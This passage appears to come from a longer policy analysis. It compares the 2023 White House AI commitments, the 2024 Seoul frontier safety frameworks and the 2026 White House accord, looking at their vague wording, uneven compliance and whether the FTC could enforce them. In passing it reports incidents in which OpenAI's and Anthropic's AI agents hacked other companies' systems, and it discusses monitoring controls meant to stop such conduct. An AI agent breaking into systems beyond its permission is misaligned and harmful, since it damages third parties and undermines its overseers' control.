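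The scoring also gives a rough measure of how precisely the commitments are worded. Two of the researchers judged every case independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. Two people who each answer yes about half the time would agree on about half the cases by chance. If both researchers said yes as often as the final scores did, their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement, even though they had already made the questions simpler than the commitments. They named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, along with differences in how much detail the companies published.

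Wang and colleagues had to score the vaguest clauses generously, so they credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter reader could have withheld the point and been equally consistent with the text. The researchers ended up questioning whether such high-level commitments mean anything.

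For at least one commitment, the scoring is stricter than the pledge. Companies promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws *or* to add their AI systems to an existing bounty scheme. The researchers scored these as two separate indicators, so a company that did one of them fulfilled the pledge but scored only 50%. The average score for this commitment was 34.4%, although half of the companies had done at least one of the two.

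The scale also does not account for whether the scope clause covered a company's model. The researchers scored each company on its flagship, which for Microsoft was Phi-4, a comparatively small model. If the July clause refers to the industry's frontier on the day of release, it almost certainly did not cover Phi-4. The scores are best read as measuring how much companies visibly did in the spirit of the text.

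### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had signed, and both had at least 15 months before the cut-off, so this gap does not show that the pledge worked better on the companies that joined first or that their two extra months made the difference.

Showing that signing changed what companies did would require their scores from before they signed, or the scores of similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues have neither, and they suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. The White House began with leading developers, which already had red teams and published long technical reports on their models. Inflection, the only company in the first group outside the Frontier Model Forum (an industry association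 for developers of the most advanced models), scored only 37%, as low as any of the September signatories. Without Inflection, the first group's average is 74.4%.

A single clause of the public reporting commitment asked companies both to describe what their models could do and to publish safety evaluations. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would have done without the pledge. The researchers attribute this to market forces, since customers want to know what they are buying. Only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard.

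### One text for different businesses

Watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment, 92.2%, and 14 companies got full marks. Many of them, including Anthropic, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI, got full marks by default because they had no flagship model that made sound or images. Companies that did have such models still averaged about 84%, helped by an industry standard for labelling content, although Apple scored zero.

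Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, got 14 of the 30 points, including seven for duties that did not apply to it (four for watermarking and three for the security of model weights). Scale AI, best known for preparing training data for other developers, got no such allowance on weights and scored zero there. Even careful researchers had trouble deciding what the security clause required of companies that mostly do not build models.

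Narrow scope is a separate problem from vagueness. "Limit access to the weights" is a clear instruction, but it requires almost nothing of a company without valuable weights. A convenor who wants one text for a model developer, a chip maker and a software vendor can write specific duties that some signatories will satisfy automatically, or general ones that each can apply to its own business in some way. The 2023 commitments contain both kinds. Wang and colleagues would tailor commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain.

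### Critics and defenders

Some doubts about the commitments were about how strict they were, more than how vague. In July 2023 several companies already published some information about their models and withheld the rest, citing competition and safety. The London law firm Slaughter and May asked in its commentary *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* whether the pledge would make them release any more than they were happy to. The later scores suggest that the question was justified.

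*Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Nonnecke, 2023) is one of the fuller defences of the commitments. Brandie Nonnecke, who then directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, conceded that it was easy to call them "too weak, too vague, and too late". But she thought they might be the strongest steps possible in the United States, where party politics often blocks legislation.

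She first argued that the commitments would help the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Testing and reporting would produce documents that the commission could use as evidence. This is a good argument for the more precise clauses, such as the promise of a report on every significant new model, but it is much harder to show that a company deceived anyone by "committing generally" to protect children.

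Nonnecke also argued that voluntary disclosure avoids a constitutional problem. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a court struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about political advertisements, because it violated their right to free speech. A law that forced AI companies to open up their models might fail for the same reason. This is a reason to prefer a voluntary promise to a law, but a voluntary promise can still include a deadline. Nonnecke also credited the companies with promising tools that would give auditors and researchers access to data and models. The text contains no such promise, and the only tools it mentions are for checking whether a company's system made a particular piece of content.

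Her third argument, that the commitments would encourage rivals to share information about dangers, has held up better. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might also calm fears that antitrust law forbade such cooperation. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could credit seven of the 16 companies with belonging to a forum that shared information on risks, mostly because they were members of the Frontier Model Forum. All 16 had joined the looser consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which satisfied the wording of the pledge.

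## Letting each company set its own limits: the 2024 Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at Seoul in May 2024, let each company set its own limits on how dangerous a model may be. Each company promises to publish a safety framework and choose its own thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it must strengthen its precautions or stop. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets the next AI summit, in France, as the deadline and lists the topics a framework must cover, but it does not name any dangerous capability for which every company must set a threshold. Countries similarly set their own climate targets under the Paris Agreement.

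The convenor in the five-firm example could also have got every signature by asking each firm to publish its own testing standard, instead of using a weak or vague clause. The strictest firm would then write down level 9 and the most reluctant level 2, and both would have kept the promise. When signed, this promise would be no more demanding than "appropriate testing". But once the firms published their standards, outsiders could see that one took "appropriate" to mean level 9 and another level 2.

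The idea came from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) already had frameworks, and the Seoul text drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. The central duty therefore required little new from those three. The other 13 signatories had less than nine months to write a kind of document they had never published.

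### What the eight paragraphs require

| Paragraph | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Whether to assess before and during training, and which outside tests to consider |
| II | To set thresholds and check whether a model has crossed them | Which risks are severe, and where each threshold lies |
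| III | To explain how it will choose and apply protective measures | Which measures, and how strong |
| IV | To set out what it will do at a threshold and, in the extreme, to halt | Whether the remaining risk is below the threshold |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | To keep to the first five paragraphs and give staff responsibility for them | What counts as "sufficient" resources |
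| VII | To tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments | What is too sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Whether outsiders take part |

The word "will" introduces the eight paragraphs of the commitments, which makes the obligations look firm, but most of the detail that would make them precise is in seven sentences that use "should". For example, companies "should" explain how they arrived at their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A note at the end adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is the right test of precision, but the companies do not promise to meet it.

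Paragraph II defines a threshold as the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The passive verb leaves out who decides what is intolerable. In practice the company decides, because it writes the framework, and governments have a say only "as appropriate". The text also does not define "severe" or "adequately".

Companies have interpreted "severe" very differently. According to METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, Google DeepMind's framework covers five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that pursue aims of their own. The framework of G42, an Emirati company, covers biological threats and cyberattacks. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, but sets no threshold for withholding a model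 that could help design a pathogen.

The promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" is more drastic than anything in the 2023 White House commitments. But it applies only if a company has set a threshold for the danger in question, finds that the model has reached it, and concludes that no protective measure can bring the risk back down. The company makes each of these judgments itself, and it chooses the threshold, which may be a number or a description, after signing. If it sets the threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it, the promise requires almost nothing.

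Paragraph VII lets a company withhold information in two cases. The first is when publishing it would increase risk, which is sensible, since a full report on testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons might teach someone how to build one. The second is when the information is commercially sensitive and the harm from disclosing it is "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company itself weighs that harm against the public's interest in knowing. It "should" still show the withheld material to trusted outsiders such as its home government, but again only "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII is weaker but clearer. A company that lets no outsider examine its models can comply by saying so, and critics can then quote the admission.

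### Changing the limits afterwards

The preamble allows the companies' approaches to "evolve", given "the evolving state of the science", if they explain the changes publicly. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, specifically praised this flexibility in the announcement.

The clause was reasonable, because a threshold that made sense in 2024 might no longer make sense two years later. But it can be read strictly, so that only a scientific finding justifies a change, or leniently, so that any stated reason is enough. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some cite what competitors might do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit has outside experts grade AI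 companies. That reason is acceptable under the lenient reading but not the strict one, since a competitor's behaviour is not a finding about AI, and the Seoul text appoints nobody to decide which reading applies.

The duty to give reasons is easier to check, because an outsider can do so by reading a document. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some revisions to the frameworks had weakened commitments without clear justification. If they are right, some companies have broken one of the few promises in the text that can be checked this way.

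### Old promises in softer words

One sentence of the preamble restates the eight White House commitments of 2023 as "current best practices", several of them in weaker terms. In 2023 the companies promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information, but at Seoul they promised "to work toward information sharing". Their 2023 promise to restrict access to model weights became a promise "to invest in" safeguards for the weights.

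Nine of the sixteen Seoul signatories had also signed the 2023 text, so comparing the two is a fairly good test of whether adding companies loosens the wording. The Seoul wording covers the same subjects more loosely, as one would expect if it had to be acceptable to every signatory. But condensing 1,200 words into one sentence would also make them somewhat less firm, and nothing in the public record shows that any of the seven new signatories objected to the original wording.

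### One capability, two thresholds

In 2025, OpenAI and Meta each set a threshold for a model that could help people with little training make known biological or chemical weapons. METR quotes the two thresholds side by side.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating such a weapon, meaning help beyond what the novice would have had with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may not release a model rated High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, but it may keep developing the model with suitable security. OpenAI requires safeguards against these risks during development only at a higher level, "Critical", which a model reaches if, for instance, it lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat.

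In one of the scenarios in Meta's Frontier AI Framework, small groups with low or moderate skill become able to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. Meta assesses how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops developing it.

Suppose each company trains a model that would let a few people with basic training make a known chemical weapon. What each must do depends on what other models are already available:

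| Situation | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| No other available model gives this help | May continue development, but must add safeguards before release | Must stop development if it cannot reduce the risk |
| A rival's free model already gives the same help | The same, because the comparison is with the tools of 2021 | Need not stop, if "uniquely" takes the rival's model into account |

Meta's rule is stricter in the first case and probably looser in the second, though its lower thresholds might still restrict release. Both companies nonetheless comply with paragraph II, because each has set a threshold and described what crossing it would look like. The paragraph does not specify whether a company should compare its model with a world that has no such AI or with the models its rivals have already released.

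That omission could matter a great deal, because if every company measured its models only against everyone else's, each slightly more dangerous release would make the next one acceptable, and no company would ever cross a threshold. Several companies do measure risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken collectively. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Meta with the only thresholds based on outcomes, but judged its trigger for protective measures too high. Meta announced a replacement framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework adds loss of control over a model to the catastrophic outcomes it covers.

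### Who published, and when

The deadline was 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of frameworks, lists eleven companies, including xAI, which had only a draft. The copy probably dates from within a few weeks of the deadline, since it includes the companies that joined on 7 February among the signatories but does not yet have Nvidia's framework. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve that December.

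| Status | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit, or in the same month | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
| Published in July 2024, before signing | Magic | 1 |
| On the list by about the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft) | 7 |
| Added by the end of 2025, probably by March | Nvidia | 1 |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
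| No framework on METR's later list | 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

According to METR, IBM summarised its existing AI governance without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both companies among the eight of 20 signatories that had failed as of November 2025. The eight include all three Chinese signatories.

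Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. The two governments had advertised the signatories' geographical spread, but most of the companies that provided it had not published one.

A more recent index from the Future of Life Institute uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and covers seven of the signatories. It found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral still had not published a framework almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral may have one that the public cannot see, because it signed the European Union's code of practice, under which companies give a framework to EU officials. On safety frameworks, Z.ai got a D- and Mistral an F. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, also got a D- and an F. Signing without publishing made no visible difference to the grade, though four companies are too few to prove anything.

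Counting published frameworks also overstates how fully companies complied with the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the first sixteen signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of it. Meta was one of the ten, although it had published a framework. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

The timing suggests that the pledge caused some of this. Four companies had frameworks in September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), and about six months later twelve did. Some companies might have written one anyway, because customers and regulators were asking about severe risks. But Meta opens its 2025 framework by citing the commitments it signed in May 2024, and it copies their definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Of the 13 original signatories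 that had no framework when they signed, seven now have one. That is a respectable result for a pledge without penalties, but far short of what the companies promised.

### Is the joint text looser than the companies' own?

If the Seoul text is loosely worded because governments wanted more companies to sign, the leading signatories' own documents should be more precise, and on thresholds they are. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 names a specific capability: significantly helping people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. A company could dispute what "significantly" means, but the Seoul text does not name any capability. Immature science would also explain why the governments left this out, so this comparison does not show which explanation is right.

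On halting, however, half of the twelve companies that published a framework left out something that the joint text says they will do. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks that deal with pausing and similar steps soften them with phrases such as "may consider".

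Reluctant companies signed a firmer promise than they would write for themselves, probably because each could decide when the promise would apply. A company with full control over its own thresholds gives up very little by promising to stop at them, so this is probably not the exception to Underdal's law that it first appears to be.

The Seoul commitments are unusually firm about withdrawing products, which makes competition law a less likely reason for loose wording on that subject. But competition law might help explain why the commitments set no common threshold. Rivals who each choose their own limit are not agreeing to restrict supply at the same point, and their lawyers would probably be more comfortable with that.

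Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the research group SaferAI, provide the best evidence on how loose the individual documents are. They graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard is demanding because the other industries have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than that.

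The researchers then combined the best scores that any company had achieved on each criterion. A hypothetical company that adopted every best practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where this company would score 75% against a median of 20%. It was narrowest for risk analysis, at 39% against 17%.

Immature science can explain why no company did well at analysing risks, but it is a poor explanation for the gap in governance. The median company scored zero on naming an executive responsible for risk, which requires no discovery about AI. The effort to attract signatories cannot explain this gap either, so some of the looseness of the Seoul text probably comes from the companies' own wish to keep their options open.

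### The governments' own promise

A common standard could still have come from governments. On 22 May 2024, the second day of the summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. According to the UK government, they would decide together when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate mitigation. The companies' commitments allow for such shared thresholds, since under paragraph II the companies' own thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" to which their home governments are party.

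The Paris summit in February 2025 does not appear to have produced any shared thresholds. By then, the summits were turning to other subjects. Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, writes that the series began with the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in 2023, broadened through Seoul and Paris, and focused on real-world impact in New Delhi in February 2026. The sentence on international agreements therefore has little to refer to, and each company still has to observe only its own threshold.

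The governments faced the same difficulty as the companies, but with more parties. Setting a shared threshold would have required 27 countries to accept the same precise limit. They readily agreed to develop a threshold because that promise did not yet commit anyone to a specific level.

### New Delhi, 2026

Companies made another joint pledge at the Indian summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February 2026. Fortune (2026) called it "a pair of safety commitments". In the first, companies agreed to use anonymised and aggregated data to advance understanding of how people use AI and inform policy on jobs and other matters. The second covered multilingual and contextual evaluations, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026).

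As the minister and the press described them, neither commitment tightened anything agreed at Seoul. They did not add a threshold, a new deadline for the missing frameworks or a condition for halting. Testing in more languages has some bearing on safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. But the minister presented the pledge as "a shared commitment for inclusive and shared AI", LatestLY reported, and inclusion was plainly the main purpose. Inclusion was also easy for Indian start-ups and American laboratories to agree on.

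### An empty promise, or documents worth having

Critics can fairly say that letting companies set their own limits removed the pledge's main content. A company that chooses its own threshold, tests its own model and judges its own precautions has promised to do what it thinks is right, which it would presumably have claimed to do anyway. It can also revise the threshold when a model gets close to it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the latest grades as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

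Defenders can point out that the comparison between OpenAI and Meta was possible only because the companies published their frameworks. A common clause requiring "appropriate thresholds" would have hidden the difference between them. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to a measure, it becomes harder for others to claim it is impractical. Even Tyler Johnston, director of the Midas Project, which failed six of the companies, called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" in the announcement of those results.

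The defence works well for the companies that published frameworks and hardly at all for the eight that did not. It also depends on someone reading the frameworks and on the companies caring what that reader says. There is some evidence that people read them but much less that the companies care, given that several leading companies have since weakened their promises to pause. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account. California now fines large developers that break their own frameworks, but what counts as a violation is still unclear, and a framework that says a company "may consider" pausing gives a court very little to enforce.

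## Stating beliefs in place of promises: the 2026 White House accord

Much of the September 2026 accord describes what its signatories think a company should do. It opens with "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It then lists four layers of control that each company should have. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile blog post, points out that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout.

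This kind of wording is the loosest form of obligation, but the companies made a firmer commitment to meet. According to Business Standard, they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They can keep that promise even if the meetings produce no standards.

The last sentence of the accord, however, reverses much of this softening. The signatories repeat their belief that the controls and audits are critical, then add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. "Committed to" is still looser than "will", since a company can be committed to something for years without doing it. But a company that never hired an auditor would have broken its word. The harder problem is that the text is rarely precise enough for an outsider to tell when a company has failed.

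### Four layers of control

| Layer | What each company should do | What the text leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and use, and stop them from hacking | What makes controls "robust", which models are frontier models, and which findings should halt a release |
| 2. Internal team | "Empower" a team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size, its independence from the people who build the models, and its power to delay a release |
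| 3. Outside auditor or evaluator | "Partner with" one to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" | Who qualifies as independent, how much access they get, and how often they look |
| 4. Board committee | Designate an "independent committee" of directors to oversee the other layers | Whom the committee must be independent of, how often it meets, and whether it can overrule managers |

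The strictest wording is in the first layer, which calls for controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". On a strict reading, a single break-in violates this. Two of the six signatories would then have failed before they signed, since the Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked other companies' systems. A more lenient reading is that the controls only have to aim at preventing break-ins, in which case an incident shows only that they need improvement.

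The third layer has a less obvious gap, because the outsider checks whether the controls work "as intended" and the company decides what it intends. If a company intends to run one automated check a month, an auditor who confirms that it does so can give it a clean report, even if the check would miss every serious danger.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares this layer to the independent audits that banks and public companies routinely undergo. The comparison is fair in principle, but financial auditors work to detailed accounting standards that their clients did not write, and the accord has no equivalent standards yet.

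Even the reference to a board committee leaves unclear which board is meant. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so its committee might belong to a board that also oversees a rocket business. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to be independent.

None of the layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditors report to the board committee, so the public may never learn what they found, even though the signatories present the system as a way to give customers and the public confidence.

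### Rewriting the auditor clause

An outsider could check a clause like this much more easily:

> By 31 March 2027, each company will hire an outside evaluator that has done no other paid work for it since 2024. The evaluator will test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before the company releases it. The company will publish the evaluator's report within 30 days of release, leaving out only passages that the evaluator agrees would help someone cause serious harm.

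The first sentence sets a deadline and a test of independence. The second replaces "frontier model" with an amount of computing, the same figure that California's Senate Bill 53 uses. The third gives outsiders a document to read and stops the company from deciding alone what to remove. Some uncertainty remains because companies do not always disclose how much computing they used, and people can disagree about what counts as "serious harm".

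This version is also more stringent than the accord, because it adds a duty to test every large model and a duty to publish. A clause can be precise without being stringent:

> By 31 December 2026, each company will hire an outside auditor and publish the auditor's name.

Anyone could check this in January, but the auditor might spend only one afternoon at the company, so even a firm that feared strict oversight could have signed it comfortably. Reluctance to accept a strict duty therefore does not explain why the accord contains no dates.

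### The dates added in December

The companies accepted some deadlines two months later. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House then announced that the companies had agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting their internal controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. They also committed to "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027.

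The wording for the fourth layer was softer. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, so a company whose committee first meets in June could still claim that it had aimed for January.

These dates made the accord more precise, and no signatory dropped out. They did little to make it stricter, because the companies still choose the auditor and the scope of the work. "Minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum for all six companies or a different one for each. The White House listed the same six companies as in September, with SpaceX in place of xAI. The report of the meeting mentions no new signatory and names no auditor.

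Two months after OpenAI signed the accord with five rival labs, the promise to meet and set standards had apparently not achieved much. On 30 November, OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Developers would measure capability partly by perplexity, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI conceded that interpreting such standards would always take some judgment, but its proposal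 includes a unit of measurement, which the accord lacks.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due by early February 2027.

### From a state dinner to a signed text

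More is public about the origins of this text than about those of either earlier pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation at the White House state dinner for President Xi on 24 September, five days before the signing. Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and the two discussed concerns about AI regulation (*How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact*, NDTV, 2026).

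Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about principles that the major AI companies could agree on before their next meeting with Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win their support. Politico's sources, whom Stan cites, called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, but two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text before the lunch where the executives agreed to it. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

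Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch but did not sign. Neither did Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD or Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Their reasons are unclear. AMD and Palantir are not leading developers of frontier models, so the accord would have required little of them, but Nvidia, which is best known for chips, did sign. Microsoft's and Amazon's decisions are harder to explain, because both companies had signed the pledges of 2023 and 2024. They may have objected to a clause or not had time to get approval from their lawyers.

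### What the signatories had said on their own

Earlier in September, some of the same companies had asked for much more. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match that commitment.

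An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model while staff are still training it. The accord's third layer allows embedded evaluators but does not require them, since an auditor who visits once a year would also qualify. The accord leaves out Amodei's proposal on pace, and the companies agreed instead to meet about standards. On the day of the signing, Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

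The accord demands less than Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly called for, though AI Central wrongly concludes that this is true of all six signatories. *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese news report from 24h, cites Politico's reporting that Zuckerberg had opposed an independent AI regulator in an August telephone call with Trump. The regulator would have been modelled on FINRA, the non-profit body that polices American stockbrokers. The report adds that Zuckerberg wanted each laboratory to set its own pace and that Huang rejected calls for a pause.

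Anthropic and OpenAI's own promises still stand, even though both companies signed a looser one. Both can still admit embedded evaluators, and critics can still hold them to that promise. But the two companies failed to get the same promise from Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

### Which cause fits best

The accord is therefore looser than what two of its leading signatories had each promised on their own on the same subject that month, as one would expect if the drafter was seeking signatures. Immature science can hardly explain the difference, since Anthropic had already promised to give evaluators access.

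A remark by Zuckerberg, the accord's principal drafter, also supports this explanation. He told reporters that the accord was a start and one "that the whole industry could come to". This is direct evidence of a wish for a text that everyone could sign, which for the earlier pledges has to be inferred from the result.

But Zuckerberg's own preferences would have produced much the same text. Someone who wants each laboratory to set its own pace would naturally write that every company is responsible for "its own technology" and leave out coordination on speed. If Zuckerberg was also the executive least willing to accept outside control, the text he wanted was also the text the least willing signatory would accept. Only the drafts could show whether his preferences or the search for signatures explains more of the wording. His preferences do if the first version already had no dates and no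 embedded evaluators, and the search for signatures does if other executives struck them out.

Haste explains some of the remaining vagueness, since the wording is loose throughout the accord, even in the clause on an internal team, to which nobody is known to have objected. The December dates also suggest haste, since the companies accepted within about two months what they had left out when they had five days.

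The accord probably lacks dates and definitions because it was written in a hurry. It probably lacks duties on pace and embedded evaluators partly because of Zuckerberg's views and partly because he needed other signatures. The accord is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that pledges get reduced to what every signer will accept. It also didn't depend on "the whole industry" signing, since Microsoft and Amazon stayed out.

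### A start, or too much faith in self-policing

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the harm. Pascal's objection would apply to a precise voluntary pledge as well as a vague one.

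AI Central makes a different complaint, that every signatory already operates all four layers, which would make the accord weak as well as vague. AP says more cautiously that the companies already take some of the steps in some form or had previously promised them. The December announcement also suggests that AI Central overstates the point, since the companies would not have needed a deadline for getting an internal team and an external auditor if they all had both already.

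The fullest defence is *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It argues that flexible duties can keep up with the technology, and that letting companies choose their own auditors avoids the problems of government licensing. An outside audit might also find a flaw before it hurts anyone. These are reasonable arguments for leaving the method of testing open, but not for omitting how often the auditor comes or who reads the report. The same article calls the companies' duties "explicit and clear" but later asks who would determine whether their controls are "robust".

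The December dates have given a little support to Zuckerberg's defence that this is a start. One accord is not enough to show whether such beginnings usually lead to precise rules or help to delay legislation.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

The Cato Institute argues, much as Nonnecke did for the 2023 commitments, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies that break their word. Under its long-standing policy, the commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

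Broken promises can meet this test. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook, now Meta, of deceiving users by breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled by accepting an order governing its conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. This sequence is typical because the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception but can seek penalties once the company breaks an order.

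The wording of a pledge affects how much the commission would have to prove. The table compares three simplified versions of the promise, assuming that a company hires no auditor.

| Wording | What the FTC would probably have to show |
|---|---|
| "We believe each company should hire an auditor" | The company did not really believe this, or consumers reasonably understood that it had an auditor or would get one |
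| "We are committed to hiring an auditor" | The company had no serious plan to hire one, or delayed so long that the statement became misleading |
| "We will hire an auditor by 31 December 2026" | The date passed and the company had no auditor |

In each case the commission would also have to show that the statement mattered to consumers. The signatories have made that somewhat easier by presenting the controls as a reason for customers to trust the technology.

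The words "believe" and "should" therefore make a case harder but not hopeless, since an opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it or if it implies a false statement of fact. The accord's last sentence also moves it from the first row to the second. Zuckerberg went further in a post the next day, writing that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to implementing robust internal controls". A lawyer for the commission would surely quote that. The December dates belong in the third row, but the White House announced them, so a company might deny making the statement itself.

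Vague adjectives are probably a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the verbs. Calling a company's controls "robust" is close to the general boasts that courts often refuse to treat as factual claims. The commission could more easily bring a case if a company had no auditor, which is a matter of fact, than if its auditor was useless.

The FTC would also have to be willing to enforce the accord. On 30 September it disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AI Central, the investigation had begun weeks earlier and concerns how the companies disclosed and contained incidents with their agents. It is not an attempt to enforce the accord. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the lunch and has described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors.

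The Cato Institute worries that the government could do too much. The accord doesn't limit the sanctions officials might impose or specify whether a clean audit protects a company. A signatory that liked the word "robust" in September because it could choose the definition might like it less if the FTC began to define it.

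## Deliberate ambiguity in diplomatic texts, and how far company pledges resemble it

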